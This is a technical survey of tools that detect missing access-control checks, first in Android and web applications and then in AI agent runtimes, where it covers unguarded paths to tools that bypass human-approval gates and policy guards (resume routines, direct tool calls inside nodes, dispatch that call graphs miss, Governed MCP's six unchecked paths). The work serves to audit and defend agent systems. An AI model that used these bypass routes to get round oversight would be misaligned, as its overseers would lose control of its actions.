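Phone makers modify Android, so the same method can have a check on one phone and lack it on another. No independent source, or "oracle", states whether a resource has the right protection, so *AceDroid* (2018) compares several instances of the resource. Developers can write the same check in many ways, so AceDroid first converts the checks to a common form so that differences in wording don't look like differences in policy. The comparison can expose a check that one maker removed, but not one that is missing from every phone because Google forgot it.

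Both tools relied largely on hand-written lists of checks, which can be incomplete, as PeX's was.

### How ACMiner finds checks and mines rules

*ACMiner* (Gorski, Andow and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to find the checks themselves with as little hand-listing as possible. Android usually denies a request by throwing a `SecurityException`, an error that stops the call, so any condition the code tests between the entry point and such an error may be part of a check. If one branch ends in a denial, the other presumably leads to something worth protecting, so the tool can find checks without identifying the protected operation.

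Some methods deny a request by returning "false" or an empty result instead. To recognise these, ACMiner needs the names of methods that perform checks. The researchers began with a list of 33 well-known ones and ran the tool. They read the methods connected with the conditions it found, added those that were really checks to the list, and repeated the process until they found no more. After about 48 hours they had 620. They then wrote 49 patterns for the names of such methods, which matched another 255, including `isValidRestriction`, which they had overlooked.

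Most of the conditions on these paths had nothing to do with security. Some ended loops, and others tested whether a value was empty. A filter of 41 rules reduced the number of conditions from 25,808 to 3,308. The manual work took roughly 130 hours, and the analysis ran in under two. Much of the manual work carries over to later versions of Android.

ACMiner then compares entry points within each service, on the theory that they do similar work. It uses association rule mining, a method for finding items that tend to occur together. Let *E* be the entry points of a service, and *X* and *Y* two separate sets of checks. The rule *X* ⇒ *Y* means that an entry point with all the checks in *X* should also have those in *Y*. Two numbers measure the evidence for it:

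> support = (entry points with all of *X* and *Y*) / (all entry points in *E*)
>
> confidence = (entry points with all of *X* and *Y*) / (entry points with all of *X*)

The tool requires a confidence of at least 85% and at least two entry points that follow the rule. It reports any entry point that has *X* but lacks part of *Y*, along with the checks that would make it consistent.

In the service that manages a phone's user accounts, the method `hasUserRestriction` tells an app whether a given user is subject to some restriction. Gorski and colleagues compare it with two others:

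| Entry point | Tests that the restriction is valid (*X*) | Tests for permission to manage users (*Y*) |
|---|---|---|
| `hasBaseUserRestriction` | Yes | Yes |
| `setUserRestriction` | Yes | Yes |
| `hasUserRestriction` | Yes | No |

The missing check let any app learn about the restrictions on other users. With only these three entry points, the confidence would be 67%, below the cut-off, so the real rule was presumably based on more examples than this simplified version.

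ACMiner records only that a check exists somewhere in an entry point's code. The team first tried to record the full logical conditions, which would have captured the order of checks and how the code combines them, but the expressions became too large in complex services. The tool therefore does not test whether a check dominates the operation, so an entry point that makes the check on one branch and performs the operation on another looks guarded.

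### Twenty-eight flaws among 453 rules

Gorski and colleagues ran ACMiner on Google's own version of Android 7.1.1:

| Stage | Entry points |
|---|---|
| All entry points to system services | 4,004 |
| With at least one recognised check | 1,995 |
| Inconsistent with others in the same service | 246 |
| With a real flaw | 28 |

The other 2,009 entry points, in the second row, have no check that ACMiner recognises, so it never compares them with anything. Many of them probably need no check, but any sensitive method whose developer forgot every check would also be in this group, which is a serious limitation. ACMiner compared `hasUserRestriction` with its neighbours only because that method still had one minor check. The tool is therefore best at finding partial omissions, whereas PeX can report a path with no check at all.

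The researchers rated seven of the 28 flaws as both serious and easy to exploit, and another 12 as serious but harder to exploit. Google had confirmed two of the flaws when the paper appeared. Half of the 28 concerned the separation between users of the same phone. For example, one method let an app find out which apps another user had installed.

The 246 entry points came with 453 suggested rules, because some had several inconsistencies. An engineer had to read about 15 rules for each one that pointed to a flaw. The other 423 had these causes:

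| Why the rule did not point to a flaw | Rules |
|---|---|
| The entry points do different work | 189 |
| Same check with different arguments | 66 |
| Noise in the recorded checks | 53 |
| Entry point reserved for special callers | 37 |
| Different groups of checks with a related meaning | 23 |
| Bugs in ACMiner | 20 |
| Harmless now, but could become a flaw after an update | 16 |
| Equivalent checks | 10 |
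| Shortcuts to speed up access | 7 |
| Faults in how the code uses a permission | 2 |

The theory that methods in one service do similar work was thus the largest single source of false alarms.

In Android's location service, ACMiner reported `getLastLocation` as inconsistent because it used `noteOp` while nine other methods used `checkOp`. The error was in the other nine methods. According to a comment in the source code, `checkOp` is not a security check, and developers must use `noteOp` or a similar function. A person who read the report noticed this, but a program that automatically changed `getLastLocation` to match the majority would have removed the only correct check. If `getLastLocation` had also used `checkOp`, ACMiner would have found no inconsistency to report.

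Gorski and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. ACMiner also ignores non-Java code and any calls the program sets up at runtime, and it stops following a path when one entry point calls another.

### RoleCast: every page is a door

A PHP web application is a collection of files, and a visitor can usually run any of them by putting its name in the web address. *RoleCast* (Son, McKinley and Shmatikov, 2011) gives the example of a blog. Its main page, `index.php`, checks whether the visitor has logged in and then loads `delete_post.php`, which deletes a post. `delete_post.php` has no check of its own, because its author expected it to run only from `index.php`. Anyone who requests it directly can delete posts without logging in. Each file is an entry point, so the developer has to repeat the check in all of them.

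RoleCast defines a sensitive operation in advance as any database query that inserts, changes or deletes data. It has no predefined description of the checks that guard these operations, so it finds them from how web developers usually write them. When a check fails, the program normally stops soon afterwards or returns to the login page, while a successful check leads into much more code. RoleCast therefore looks for branches where one side is much longer than the other, by default about 100 times as long. This filter removed 54% of the candidate branches on average.

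The second habit is to keep the code for administrators and the code for ordinary members in different files. The two kinds of user need different checks, so a tool that compared all pages together would flag member pages for lacking the administrator's check. RoleCast groups the paths to the database so that the groups share as few files as possible, and treats each group as a role. If at least half of the paths in a role test a certain variable, RoleCast treats that test as required for all of them. Without grouping by role, the tool would have raised 34 false alarms instead of three.

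RoleCast also reports any database change with no check in front of it, even if there is no pattern to compare it with. JSPblog, a small program, had three paths to a database change, and RoleCast found no branch on any of them that could have been a check. Inference by consistency could not have inferred a rule from this code, but RoleCast reported all three paths because its definition of a sensitive operation did not come from the code.

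### Links that only administrators see

*Static Detection of Access Control Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (Sun, Xu and Su, also 2011) infers access rules from an application's own links. Developers often try to protect an administrator's page by hiding the link from everyone else. The links therefore show which pages the developer meant to restrict, even if those pages have no check.

For each role, the analyst writes a few lines that give the starting pages and the values that identify the role, such as a session variable that is true for administrators. The tool then works out from the source code which pages each role can reach by following links. If *N*ₐ is the set of pages for administrators and *N*ᵤ the set for ordinary users, then

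> restricted pages = *N*ₐ \ *N*ᵤ,

which is every page in the first set that is not in the second. Next, the tool simulates an ordinary user who requests each restricted page directly. It computes a description of all the output that the page could produce for each role. If the descriptions have the same size and lead to the same redirections, the page treats both users alike, and the tool reports it.

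AWCM, a web content management system, had 47 restricted pages, and 46 of them loaded `control/common.php`, which contained the access check. The other page, which printed the contents of the whole database, loaded a `common.php` from a different directory, and that file had no check. A reviewer skimming the page could have missed the difference because the two files had the same name.

### SPACE: a catalogue of ordinary policies

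In *Finding Security Bugs in Web Applications* (2016), Near and Jackson checked applications against a catalogue of seven policies they had often seen, instead of comparing parts of the same application with each other. For example, people may read and change what they own, anyone may read a public object, users may edit only their own profile, and administrators may do anything. Their tool, SPACE, analyses web applications written with the Ruby on Rails framework. The person running it states which of the program's data types represent users, owned objects, permissions and so on, which took Near and Jackson 15 to 25 minutes per application.

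SPACE runs each action of the program with symbols in place of real input. It records every piece of data that the action could show or change, along with the condition φ under which this happens. It then tests whether the catalogue allows it. With *C* for the rules of the catalogue, the following has to hold for each recorded operation:

> *C* ∧ φ ⇒ the current user has permission for the operation

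A separate program, the Alloy Analyzer, searches for a counterexample with up to eight objects of each type.

The blogging program MediumClone has an action that changes a user's profile. The action checks that the visitor is logged in, but not that the profile belongs to the visitor. The recorded condition φ therefore did not restrict whose profile could be changed, and the analyzer quickly found a counterexample in which one user changes another's profile. With the correct check, φ becomes "the profile's owner is the current user", and no counterexample exists.

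MediumClone also let users change posts they had not written, because no part of the program checked who owned a post. Near and Jackson point out that their own earlier tool, which looked for inconsistencies, would have had difficulty finding this flaw, because the developer had forgotten the rule everywhere. SPACE reported it because its catalogue contains a rule about ownership. SPACE can therefore catch a rule that was forgotten everywhere, which PeX and ACMiner cannot, as long as the rule is a common one.

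### Results on web applications, and what the tools missed

| | RoleCast | Sun and colleagues | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 9 in PHP, 2 in JSP | 7 in PHP, two of them in two versions | 30 in Rails |
| Real flaws | 13 | 8, of which 4 were new | 23, in 8 applications |
| False alarms | 3 | 2 | 10 |

Son and colleagues separately counted four unauthorized changes that RoleCast also reported but that did little harm, such as updating a counter. Near and Jackson began with the 50 most-watched Rails applications on the code-sharing site GitHub and removed 20 that had no access control. All ten of SPACE's false alarms came from applications that had a separate policy for one field of a record, a distinction SPACE does not make.

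These false-alarm rates are far lower than ACMiner's or PeX's, partly because each tool looks for a narrower kind of flaw. RoleCast ignores queries that only read data, because it cannot distinguish one that leaks private messages from a legitimate one, such as a login page reading the stored password before anyone has logged in. It also tests whether a page checks the right variable, but not whether the check is correct. Sun and colleagues' tool missed some links that JavaScript creates in the browser, and reached between 79% and 100% of the pages it should have analysed. SPACE cannot detect a missing rule that is stricter than those in its catalogue. For instance, if a shop wants to hide card numbers even from its administrators, SPACE will accept a page that shows the numbers to them. Near and Jackson found no such policies in the 30 applications, but many of the applications were sample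 programs or abandoned projects.

Son and colleagues say they could not measure misses because nobody had a complete list of the missing checks. Gorski and colleagues could not run Kratos or AceDroid for comparison because they had no access to the code. As a result, neither evaluation gives even a relative recall like the one for PeX.

Sun and colleagues come closest to measuring recall, because they chose applications with publicly reported flaws. Their eight finds include four access-control flaws that were already known. One was in `install.php`, a set-up page that lets anyone change a calendar program's configuration if the administrator forgets to delete the page. The program links to this page openly, so the tool inferred that everyone was meant to use it, and the researchers had to add it to the restricted pages by hand. Without that help, the tool would have found three of the four.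 Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the applications may have had other known flaws that the paper does not mention. But the miss follows from the tool's main assumption, so it would recur in any application that links openly to a page it should restrict.

Later work on Android suggests that a written policy, where one exists, can reveal a different kind of flaw. Gorski (2020), in *Semi-Automated Evaluation of Access Control Enforcement in the Android Platform*, describes FReD, a tool that combines ACMiner's data with the Unix permissions on sensitive files. FReD reports any service that gives apps access to a file that those permissions would deny them. Because it takes its rule from existing file permissions, it does not have to guess the rule from the services. It found 12 vulnerable methods in Android 9, though these do not count as misses by ACMiner, which analysed an older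 version.

### One check in front of every route

The blog with the unprotected `delete_post.php` had to repeat its login check in every file. Frameworks such as Rails send each request through a router, which looks up the code for the requested address. A developer can put a check in middleware, which runs on every request before that code does, or in a filter, which runs before a group of actions.

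A shared filter is not enough if the developer has to list the actions it covers. MediumClone had two filters for user profiles:

| Action | Filter: logged in? | Filter: the right user? |
|---|---|---|
| Show the profile | Yes | Yes |
| Display the form for editing it | Yes | Yes |
| Save the changes | Yes | No |

The developer protected the form but left the action that saves it off the second list. Normal users never noticed because they reached the save action through the form. An attacker could send the request directly.

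Under a default-deny design, the check applies to every route and the developer lists the exceptions. If someone forgets to list a new action, it stays closed, so the mistake shows up as a page that doesn't work, which people report, rather than a page that's open to everyone. The design is also easier to review because the rule and its exceptions are written down, so reviewers don't have to infer from other pages whether a new one needs a login.

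Near and Jackson's results give a rough idea of how much this would help. Ten of the 23 flaws they found were missing login checks, which a default check on all routes would probably have prevented. Another 11 let people view or change things that belonged to someone else or that they had no permission to access. A default login check would do little to prevent these, since an attacker can often open an ordinary account.

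Central routing also protects only requests that go through the router. The blog's `index.php` was a kind of router with a login check, but users could bypass it because the web server would also run the other files directly. The same thing can happen in a modern framework when the developer attaches an administration panel as a separate application, or when a handler for live connections has its own entry point.

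Some routes need an exemption. People must be able to reach the login page before they log in, and a set-up page like `install.php` has to work before any accounts exist. An exemption can outlive its purpose, as the one for `install.php` does if it remains after set-up. It can also come to cover more than intended, for example if a developer exempts every address that begins with `/public/` and a colleague later puts a sensitive page there.

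Ownership is harder to check centrally because it depends on the request's arguments. One of the Android methods that ACMiner reported, `killPackageDependents`, stops the apps of whichever user the caller names. Android only lets apps that came with the phone call this method, but it did not check whether the caller may act for the named user. A central guard can make that check only if it knows which argument identifies the user or object and can look up who has rights over it.

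A tool registry in an agent runtime resembles a web application's router, and a guard that runs before every lookup covers newly registered tools by default. The guard still fails for tools that the runtime calls without the registry, for tools on an exemption list, and for calls whose arguments name a file or account the user has no right to access. Leaving a tool out of the model's prompt is like hiding a link on a web page. The tool can still be called unless the dispatcher refuses the call.

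## Agentproof: checking agent workflows before they run

The tools for Linux, Android and the web had to work out from ordinary code which steps can follow which. Many agent programs make this easier, because frameworks such as LangGraph have the developer declare the agent's steps and the transitions between them as a graph. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches this graph for faults before the agent runs. The tool can look for unguarded paths directly, with an algorithm short enough to follow by hand. But it checks only the declared graph, and an agent program can do many things that the graph leaves out.

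### One graph for four frameworks

Agentproof reads workflows written with LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). A LangGraph program adds each node and arrow explicitly. A CrewAI program gives a list of tasks, and a setting determines whether they run in sequence or under a manager. In AutoGen the order of the agents in a group can determine who acts next, and in ADK agents nest inside other agents. Agentproof converts all of these into one kind of graph:

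> *G* = (*V*, *E*, κᵥ, κₑ, *T*, *v*₀, *X*)

- *V* is the set of nodes, and *E* is the set of arrows between them.
- κᵥ gives each node a kind: entry, exit, tool, model, router, human, subgraph or pass-through.
- κₑ gives each arrow a kind: direct, conditional, parallel or loop.
- *T* lists the tools that each tool node can run. For every other kind of node, the list is empty.
- *v*₀ is the single entry node, and *X* is the set of exit nodes.

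Five of the six structural checks look for ordinary design faults, such as an exit that the workflow can never reach. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to non-urgent email but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Agentproof prints the path from the start to the step where the workflow gets stuck.

The sixth check concerns human approval. By default, it tests only whether the workflow contains a human node, so an email agent with a reviewer on one branch passes even if another branch sends mail without review. An optional version, HumanGateCov, tests every path, so it is the version relevant to complete mediation.

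### Delete the gates, then search

HumanGateCov takes a set *S* of sensitive tools and treats the human nodes as gates. It has three steps:

1. Delete every gate, along with the arrows into and out of it.
2. Search from *v*₀ along the remaining arrows and mark each node reached.
3. Report any marked node that can run a tool in *S*, with the path that leads to it.

Deleting the gates breaks every path that passes through one and leaves the others intact, so the search finds a path only if it avoids the gates, and it finds one whenever such a path exists. The check therefore has no false positives or false negatives on a given graph. It also handles several gates at once. If the urgent and non-urgent branches each have their own reviewer, neither reviewer dominates the send step, but the check accepts the workflow because every path passes through one of them.

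The same algorithm works with a policy guard as the gate. In the resumed-run example, a routine that restored a saved task sent its waiting tool call straight to the executor. An artificial start node leads to both entry points, the model turn and the resume routine. With the guard deleted, the search reaches these nodes:

| Step of the search | Faulty runtime | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start |
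| 1 | model turn, resume routine | model turn, resume routine |
| 2 | dispatcher, **executor** | dispatcher |
| 3 | nothing new | nothing new |

In the faulty runtime, the search finds the path start → resume routine → executor. After the fix, the resume routine leads only to the dispatcher. The dispatcher's only outgoing arrow led to the guard and was removed with it, so the search can't reach the executor through the resume routine.

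The search visits each node and follows each arrow at most once, so it runs in *O*(|*V*| + |*E*|) time. The faulty runtime has six nodes and six arrows. In Xavier and colleagues' tests on artificial graphs, the structural checks together took 4 milliseconds for 1,000 nodes and 105 milliseconds for 5,000. The time grew faster than the graph at the larger sizes because two of the other checks scan the arrows inefficiently. The team's own workflows have 5 to 12 nodes, so running time is no obstacle.

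HumanGateCov tests control flow only, which leaves some faults that it would accept:

- The reviewer's "reject" arrow could lead to the send step as well as the "approve" arrow. Every path would still pass the reviewer. A developer can prevent this by adding a node that only an approval leads to and using that node as the gate.
- A model node between the reviewer and the send step could rewrite the message after its approval.
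- The workflow could loop back from the send step and send a second message without returning to the reviewer. To find this, the developer can repeat the search from the nodes that follow each sensitive tool.

Agentproof also accepts rules about the order of events, but these are a poor substitute for the coverage check. One of the sample rules, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, requires an approval to follow a deployment, whereas a guard has to come before the tool call. As the paper defines it, the rule fails only if a second deployment happens before an approval, so a workflow that deploys once and never gets approval would pass.

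### Eighteen workflows, some with deliberate faults

Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 workflows for the evaluation, modelled on common patterns and known mistakes in the frameworks' examples and tutorials. Agentproof found these faults:

| Fault | Workflows |
|---|---|
| Dead end | 2 |
| Exit that the workflow cannot reach | 1 |
| Router with the wrong kind of arrow | 1 |
| Tool node that lists no tools | 1 |
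| No human node, where the policy requires one | 10 |

Five of the 18 workflows had a structural defect and ten failed the human-gate policy, which the paper gives as 27% and 55%. The team deliberately put representative defects into the workflows, so the figures show that Agentproof can find the kinds of faults its makers anticipated, but not how often developers make them in real systems. Estimating that would require workflows that other people wrote for their own use, and the team plans such a study.

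The 55% is also a weak measure of unguarded paths. The default check behind it counts only workflows with no reviewer at all, so it would miss one with a reviewer on the wrong branch. Some of the ten workflows it counted may not have needed a reviewer. The paper reports 75% precision for this check, with one false positive, but excludes arguable cases from the calculation. That implies three clear violations, one false positive and six arguable cases. The paper gives no results for HumanGateCov on the 18 workflows.

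The team tested how accurately Agentproof extracts graphs by comparing its output with hand-annotated graphs in 27 test cases: 5 for LangGraph, 7 each for CrewAI and AutoGen, and 8 for ADK. Agentproof found every node and arrow and added no incorrect ones. But the cases used stubs, simple stand-ins for the frameworks' real objects, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well the extractors handle the variety of real programs.

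Even on the stubs, the LangGraph extractor misclassified some human nodes because it recognises them by the word "human" in their names. It would mistake a review step called `manager_approval` for a model node and raise a false alarm. More dangerously, it would presumably count a step called `humanize_reply` as a reviewer even if the step only rewrites text in a friendlier tone, and HumanGateCov would then accept every path through it. In the next release, the team plans to replace the name check with LangGraph's interrupt markers, which show where the framework pauses a run.

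### Transitions that the graph leaves out

Xavier and colleagues prove that HumanGateCov is sound for the extracted graph. For the result to hold for the program as well, the extraction has to satisfy a further condition:

> every transition that the program can make ⊆ *E*

Extra arrows only cause false alarms, but one missing arrow can hide an unguarded path. The labels must also be correct, because the search uses them to find the gates and the sensitive tools.

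The resumed run violates this condition. The search above found the faulty path because someone had added the resume routine to the graph. That routine is part of the runtime, but Agentproof checks the workflow the developer declared and assumes the framework executes it faithfully. It would therefore report no unguarded path for a correct workflow, even on that faulty runtime.

Many agents also choose their tools inside a single model node. The model calls one tool, reads the result and calls another, perhaps dozens of times, before the workflow moves to the next node. If the extractor labels this node as a tool node, HumanGateCov can test whether a reviewer comes before the node, but not whether one comes before each call. If the extractor labels it as a model node, the list of tools is empty and there is nothing to check. In one of the paper's case studies, an AutoGen workflow for approving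 changes, the graph has three model nodes, one human node and no tool nodes, so HumanGateCov would pass it wherever the human node was placed. Yet the traces used to test run-time monitoring of the same workflow include a forbidden tool call.

Some frameworks let a program add agents or change the transitions while it runs. The check then applies to an outdated graph unless the program repeats it after each change. An MCP server causes a similar problem when it adds a tool during a conversation. The nodes and arrows stay the same, but the list *T* goes out of date. Xavier and colleagues leave automatic re-checking to future work.

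Finally, a node runs ordinary code, and that code can call a tool's function directly:

```python
def draft_reply(state):                  # declared as a drafting step
    text = model.invoke(state["email"])
    send_email(text)                     # not in the workflow graph
    return {"draft": text}
```

In the workflow graph, `draft_reply` leads to a reviewer, and the reviewer leads to a separate send step. But the program has already sent the draft by the time the reviewer sees it.

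### Why call graphs miss tool calls

A call graph of the code would probably include the arrow from `draft_reply` to `send_email`, because the call names its target. A developer could therefore run the same delete-and-search check on the call graph. But Python and JavaScript programs make many calls without naming the target, and agent frameworks depend on such calls:

- A decorator such as `@tool`, written above a function, hands the function to the framework, which stores it for later. No line of the developer's code then needs to call the function by name.
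- A registry lookup such as `tools[name](args)` takes the name from the model's output.
- A callback is a function that one part of a program passes to another, which calls it under a different name. An analyzer that resolves only direct calls "silently drops" this connection, as *POLYFLOW* (2026) puts it.
- With a run-time import, the program works out which module to load while it is running, perhaps from a configuration file. The analyzer may not know which source file to read.

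PeX faced the same difficulty in the Linux kernel, but C declares the types of functions and tables, which narrows the possible targets. Python offers much less help. *PyFlow* (2026) describes a call-graph tool that tries four methods in turn to resolve a call, and lists code that registers functions through decorators as one of the hard cases.

*PyCG* (Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem by recording assignments. If a program contains `handler = send_email`, PyCG records that `handler` may refer to `send_email` and adds an arrow to `send_email` for a later call to `handler`. It follows such assignments across functions and modules. But it ignores code that the program assembles as text and runs with `eval`, and the effects of `getattr`, which looks up a function by name.

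The team measured PyCG's precision at about 99.2% and its recall at about 69.9%. Almost every arrow in its graphs was correct, but about three in ten of the real ones were missing. Several later projects tested PyCG again or tried to improve on it:

- *Scalable and Precise Application-Centered Call Graph Construction for Python* (2023) introduced JARVIS, which follows the order of statements, unlike PyCG.
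- *DyPyBench* (2024) compared PyCG's graphs with the calls that real projects made while their tests ran.
- *NoCFG* (2021) includes a formal proof that its method is sound.
- *CPyGraph* (2026), the newest of these, analyses compiled Python bytecode.

| Tool | Test | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PyCG | Hand-built graphs of real packages | 69.9% |
| PyCG | Calls recorded in 39 projects | 49% |
| PyCG | JARVIS team's tests, every function an entry point | 76% |
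| JARVIS | The same tests | 82% |
| PyCG | JARVIS team's tests, call chains from the application's entry points | 61% |
| JARVIS | The same tests | 66% |
| NoCFG | Calls recorded in 5 projects | 89% |
| CPyGraph | Its makers' own benchmark | 100% |

The figures come from different tests, so they are not a ranking of the tools. The 49% is low mostly because PyCG does not model calls on built-in types such as strings, many of which a guard check can ignore. CPyGraph's 100% is hard to generalise. On PyCG's set of 112 small programs, each testing one language feature, CPyGraph and PyCG each produced a graph with no missing calls for 103. NoCFG missed 11% of the recorded calls despite its proof, because it does not support reflection, which lets a program look up functions while it runs.

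The more calls a path contains, the more likely a tool is to miss at least one of its arrows. If an unguarded path consists of *k* calls, and a tool with recall *r* finds each one independently, it finds the whole path with probability *r*ᵏ. For three calls, that is 34% with PyCG's 69.9% recall and 55% with JARVIS's 82%. In practice, misses cluster at dispatchers, so they are not independent, and one missing arrow there can hide everything behind it.

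Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, measured this effect in asciinema, a Python program that records terminal sessions. They built a call graph with the analysis tool Joern, and only 11 of the program's 134 functions were reachable from the entry points. When they ran the program, 113 of the other 123 functions executed. One of these was `pty.record`, which a security scanner had flagged for possible command injection. In a second program, Sublist3r, 19 of the 24 functions that were unreachable in the call graph also ran.

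Much of the loss in asciinema came from how it handles commands. It stores a class such as `RecordCommand` under the name `cmd`, later creates an instance of that class, and calls its `execute` method. Adding four missing arrows made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski chose the two programs because Joern's graphs disagreed with hand-built ones, so the error rates are not typical of Python. But asciinema's command handling closely resembles tool dispatch in an agent runtime.

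If the call graph of an agent runtime ends at the dispatcher in this way, delete-and-search will report no unguarded path to any tool behind it, even if the runtime has no guard. The developer can first run the search with the guard still in the graph and record the result as "unknown" for any tool it cannot reach. This check detects missing connections in the graph along the normal route to a tool, but not along another route that bypasses the guard.

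Test runs can supply some of the missing arrows, but only for routes that the tests take. When a program makes a call that the static graph lacks, *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) describes it as "a definite miss", and the developer can add the call to the graph.

JavaScript has the same problem. *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022) reports that the call graphs of CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis system, left out calls that select a property by a computed name, such as `tools[name]()`. *Call Me Maybe* (2025) describes a neural network that ranks the likely targets of a call. A developer could use it to find arrows that CodeQL missed, but not to show that none remain. As one measure of the loss, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite a false-negative rate of 47.6% against manual analysis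 for SōjiTantei, a tool that tests whether JavaScript packages can reach vulnerable functions in the libraries they use.

### AgentFlow, Agent Audit and AgentSecGraph

An analyzer can recover many of these calls if it accounts for what each framework does with a decorator or a list of tools. Three analyzers from 2026 have this built in, but none of them tests guard coverage.

AgentFlow comes closest, because its graph already contains most of the necessary information. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFlow*, modelled 143 constructs from five frameworks, including OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangGraph. The tool records each possible transfer of control in one of two forms:

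- (*a*, ⊥, *t*) means that agent *a* can pass control directly to *t*, which is a tool or another agent.
- (*a*, *g*, *t*) means that a control policy *g*, such as an approval requirement, lies between them.

In the paper's example, a research agent can hand a task to an operations agent, which can send email through a hosted tool that always requires approval. AgentFlow draws an arrow from the operations agent to the approval policy and another from the policy to the email tool. A developer could find the unguarded calls by listing every transfer of the form (*a*, ⊥, *t*) in which *t* is a sensitive tool.

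Wang and colleagues ran two queries, but not that one. The first lists an agent's components. The second reports sensitive tools whose arguments could contain text influenced by a prompt, and it follows arrows through a policy as well as direct ones. By that definition, it would report the email tool with or without the approval requirement.

They ran the second query on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub, and it flagged 238. They inspected 100 reports by hand and found that 73 were real vulnerabilities. Most of the others showed a real path to a tool that did little harm, such as one that only read a file. They also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine missed risks. The causes included tools that the program attaches at run time and custom wrappers around commands, which also cause trouble for general call-graph tools.

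In a smaller sample of 60 projects, AgentFlow finished analyzing 59 and recovered 314 tools and other capabilities, along with 60 control policies. The paper does not report accuracy separately for the policies. A coverage query that relied on them would raise a false alarm if AgentFlow had missed a policy, and it could overlook an unguarded path if AgentFlow had missed a transfer.

Agent Audit looks for dangerous code inside tools instead. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes 57 rules for faults such as a tool that runs the model's text as code, a password left in a file, or an MCP server with access to too many files. Agent Audit recognises 12 ways of declaring a tool in Python. It found 40 of the 42 vulnerabilities in the team's own benchmark and raised six false alarms, whereas Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, found ten. It did worse in a later test by another group,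 finding no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, a program for building agents (*AgentLens*, 2026).

Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, and it scans JavaScript and TypeScript only by matching text patterns. Even with a suitable rule, it could not test guard coverage, because the guard is usually in the dispatcher and the dangerous operation is in the tool. The analysis would have to follow the calls between them.

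AgentSecGraph starts from sensitive operations and looks for evidence around each one. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) applied it to 67 agent repositories and found 23,866 operations that might be sensitive, such as running a command or deleting a file. The analysis took 51 minutes on a laptop.

| Evidence found near the operation | Operations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Input from an agent or another outside source may influence it | 9,821 | 41.15% |
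| A possible guard | 3,075 | 12.88% |
| A recognised framework construct | 749 | 3.14% |

A possible guard can be a list of permitted commands, a restriction on file paths or a login check. AgentSecGraph connects it to the operation with an arrow labelled `may_guard`, but Cui stresses that the arrow does not show that the guard is complete or effective. The tool also does not test whether the guard dominates the operation. Separately, Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours from 13 repositories. Twenty had protections or limits on their use that ruled out a vulnerability under the conditions tested, one was a confirmed vulnerability, and one awaited disclosure.

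The other 87% of the operations may still be guarded, because AgentSecGraph searches only the nearby code, and many may have nothing to do with an agent's tool calls. It found possible guards for 51% of file deletions but only 1.37% of calls to external tools. Programmers often check a path on the line before deleting a file, where a local analysis can detect the check. A guard in the dispatcher can cover every external tool, but it is in a different function and often in a different file, so AgentSecGraph may find no evidence of it.

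## Governed MCP: counting the paths to one checkpoint

A guard is easier to verify if every tool call must pass through one place, because the developer can then list the routes to that place and test each one. Governed MCP, an experimental system from 2026, takes this approach. Its developer first reported that all 123 paths from agents to the system passed the guard. In July 2026 the developer withdrew that figure and published a new count, in which six paths reach protected resources without a check.

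### A gateway in the kernel

Governed MCP is part of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. *Elastic Gang* (2026), which covers another part of the project, describes a kernel of about 232,000 lines written in Rust, with a built-in engine for running language models. Agents run as WebAssembly, a code format designed to run in a sandbox. Code in the sandbox cannot open a file or a network connection by itself. To do either, or to call an MCP tool, it must call a host function that the kernel supplies.

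Each host function passes the request to a six-layer gateway in the kernel. The gateway checks that the call is well formed, looks up the agent's trust level, applies a rate limit and searches the arguments for known attack patterns. It then uses a language model to judge whether the action looks dangerous, and finally checks the call against a set of written rules. If the language model is unavailable, the gateway denies the call, whereas most hooks in Claude Code let a call continue by default when they fail.

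On the developer's own benchmark of 101 tool calls, the gateway allowed seven of the 37 dangerous ones and blocked nine of the 64 harmless ones. All 101 had reached the gateway, so even a perfect score would not have been evidence of complete mediation.

### Three arguments for complete mediation

The first argument is a list of the host functions that the sandbox could reach. The original version had 15 functions: 12 for basic operations, such as files and networking, and three for MCP tools. Each calls `governance_check_host()`. If the list is complete and every function on it waits for an "allow" before acting, no call from the sandbox can avoid the gateway. Reading 15 functions is a much smaller task for a reviewer than searching the kernel for every operation that touches a file.

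The second argument relies on Rust's visibility rules. The kernel function `call_tool_raw` runs an MCP tool without any check, and its wrapper, `call_tool`, performs the check first. The developer marked the raw function `pub(crate)`, so the Rust compiler lets only code in the same crate (a unit that Rust compiles together) call it, and agents cannot name it.

This rule hides the raw function from agents but not from the rest of the kernel's code. The gateway and WebAssembly interface files are both in `boot/src`, so they probably belong to the same crate. If so, a programmer could add a host function that calls `call_tool_raw` directly, and it would compile. Making the raw function private to the gateway's module would be safer, because a reviewer would then have to search only that module for unguarded calls.

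The third argument is a test. The developer generated a list of paths from the WebAssembly interface definition, ran each one and checked a counter inside the gateway. The test passed if the counter went up exactly once for each path.

A path that skipped the gateway would leave its counter at zero, so the test can find an unguarded path if that path is on the list. But the counter, like a log of Cursor's hooks, records only that the check ran, so a tester also has to make the gateway deny each call and confirm that no file changed and no message left the machine.

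### From 123 paths to 59

The original figure of 123 paths came from counting variations of the 15 host functions, an average of 8.2 per function. The list had a separate path for each combination of argument types and each error branch that led to an operation with side effects. Every path therefore began at a host function, and the developer already believed that all the host functions called the gateway.

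The July 2026 revision replaced this list with a new test harness that counted 59 paths:

| Result | Paths |
|---|---|
| Pass through the gateway | 43 |
| Need no verdict | 10 |
| Reach a resource without a check | 6 |
| Total | 59 |

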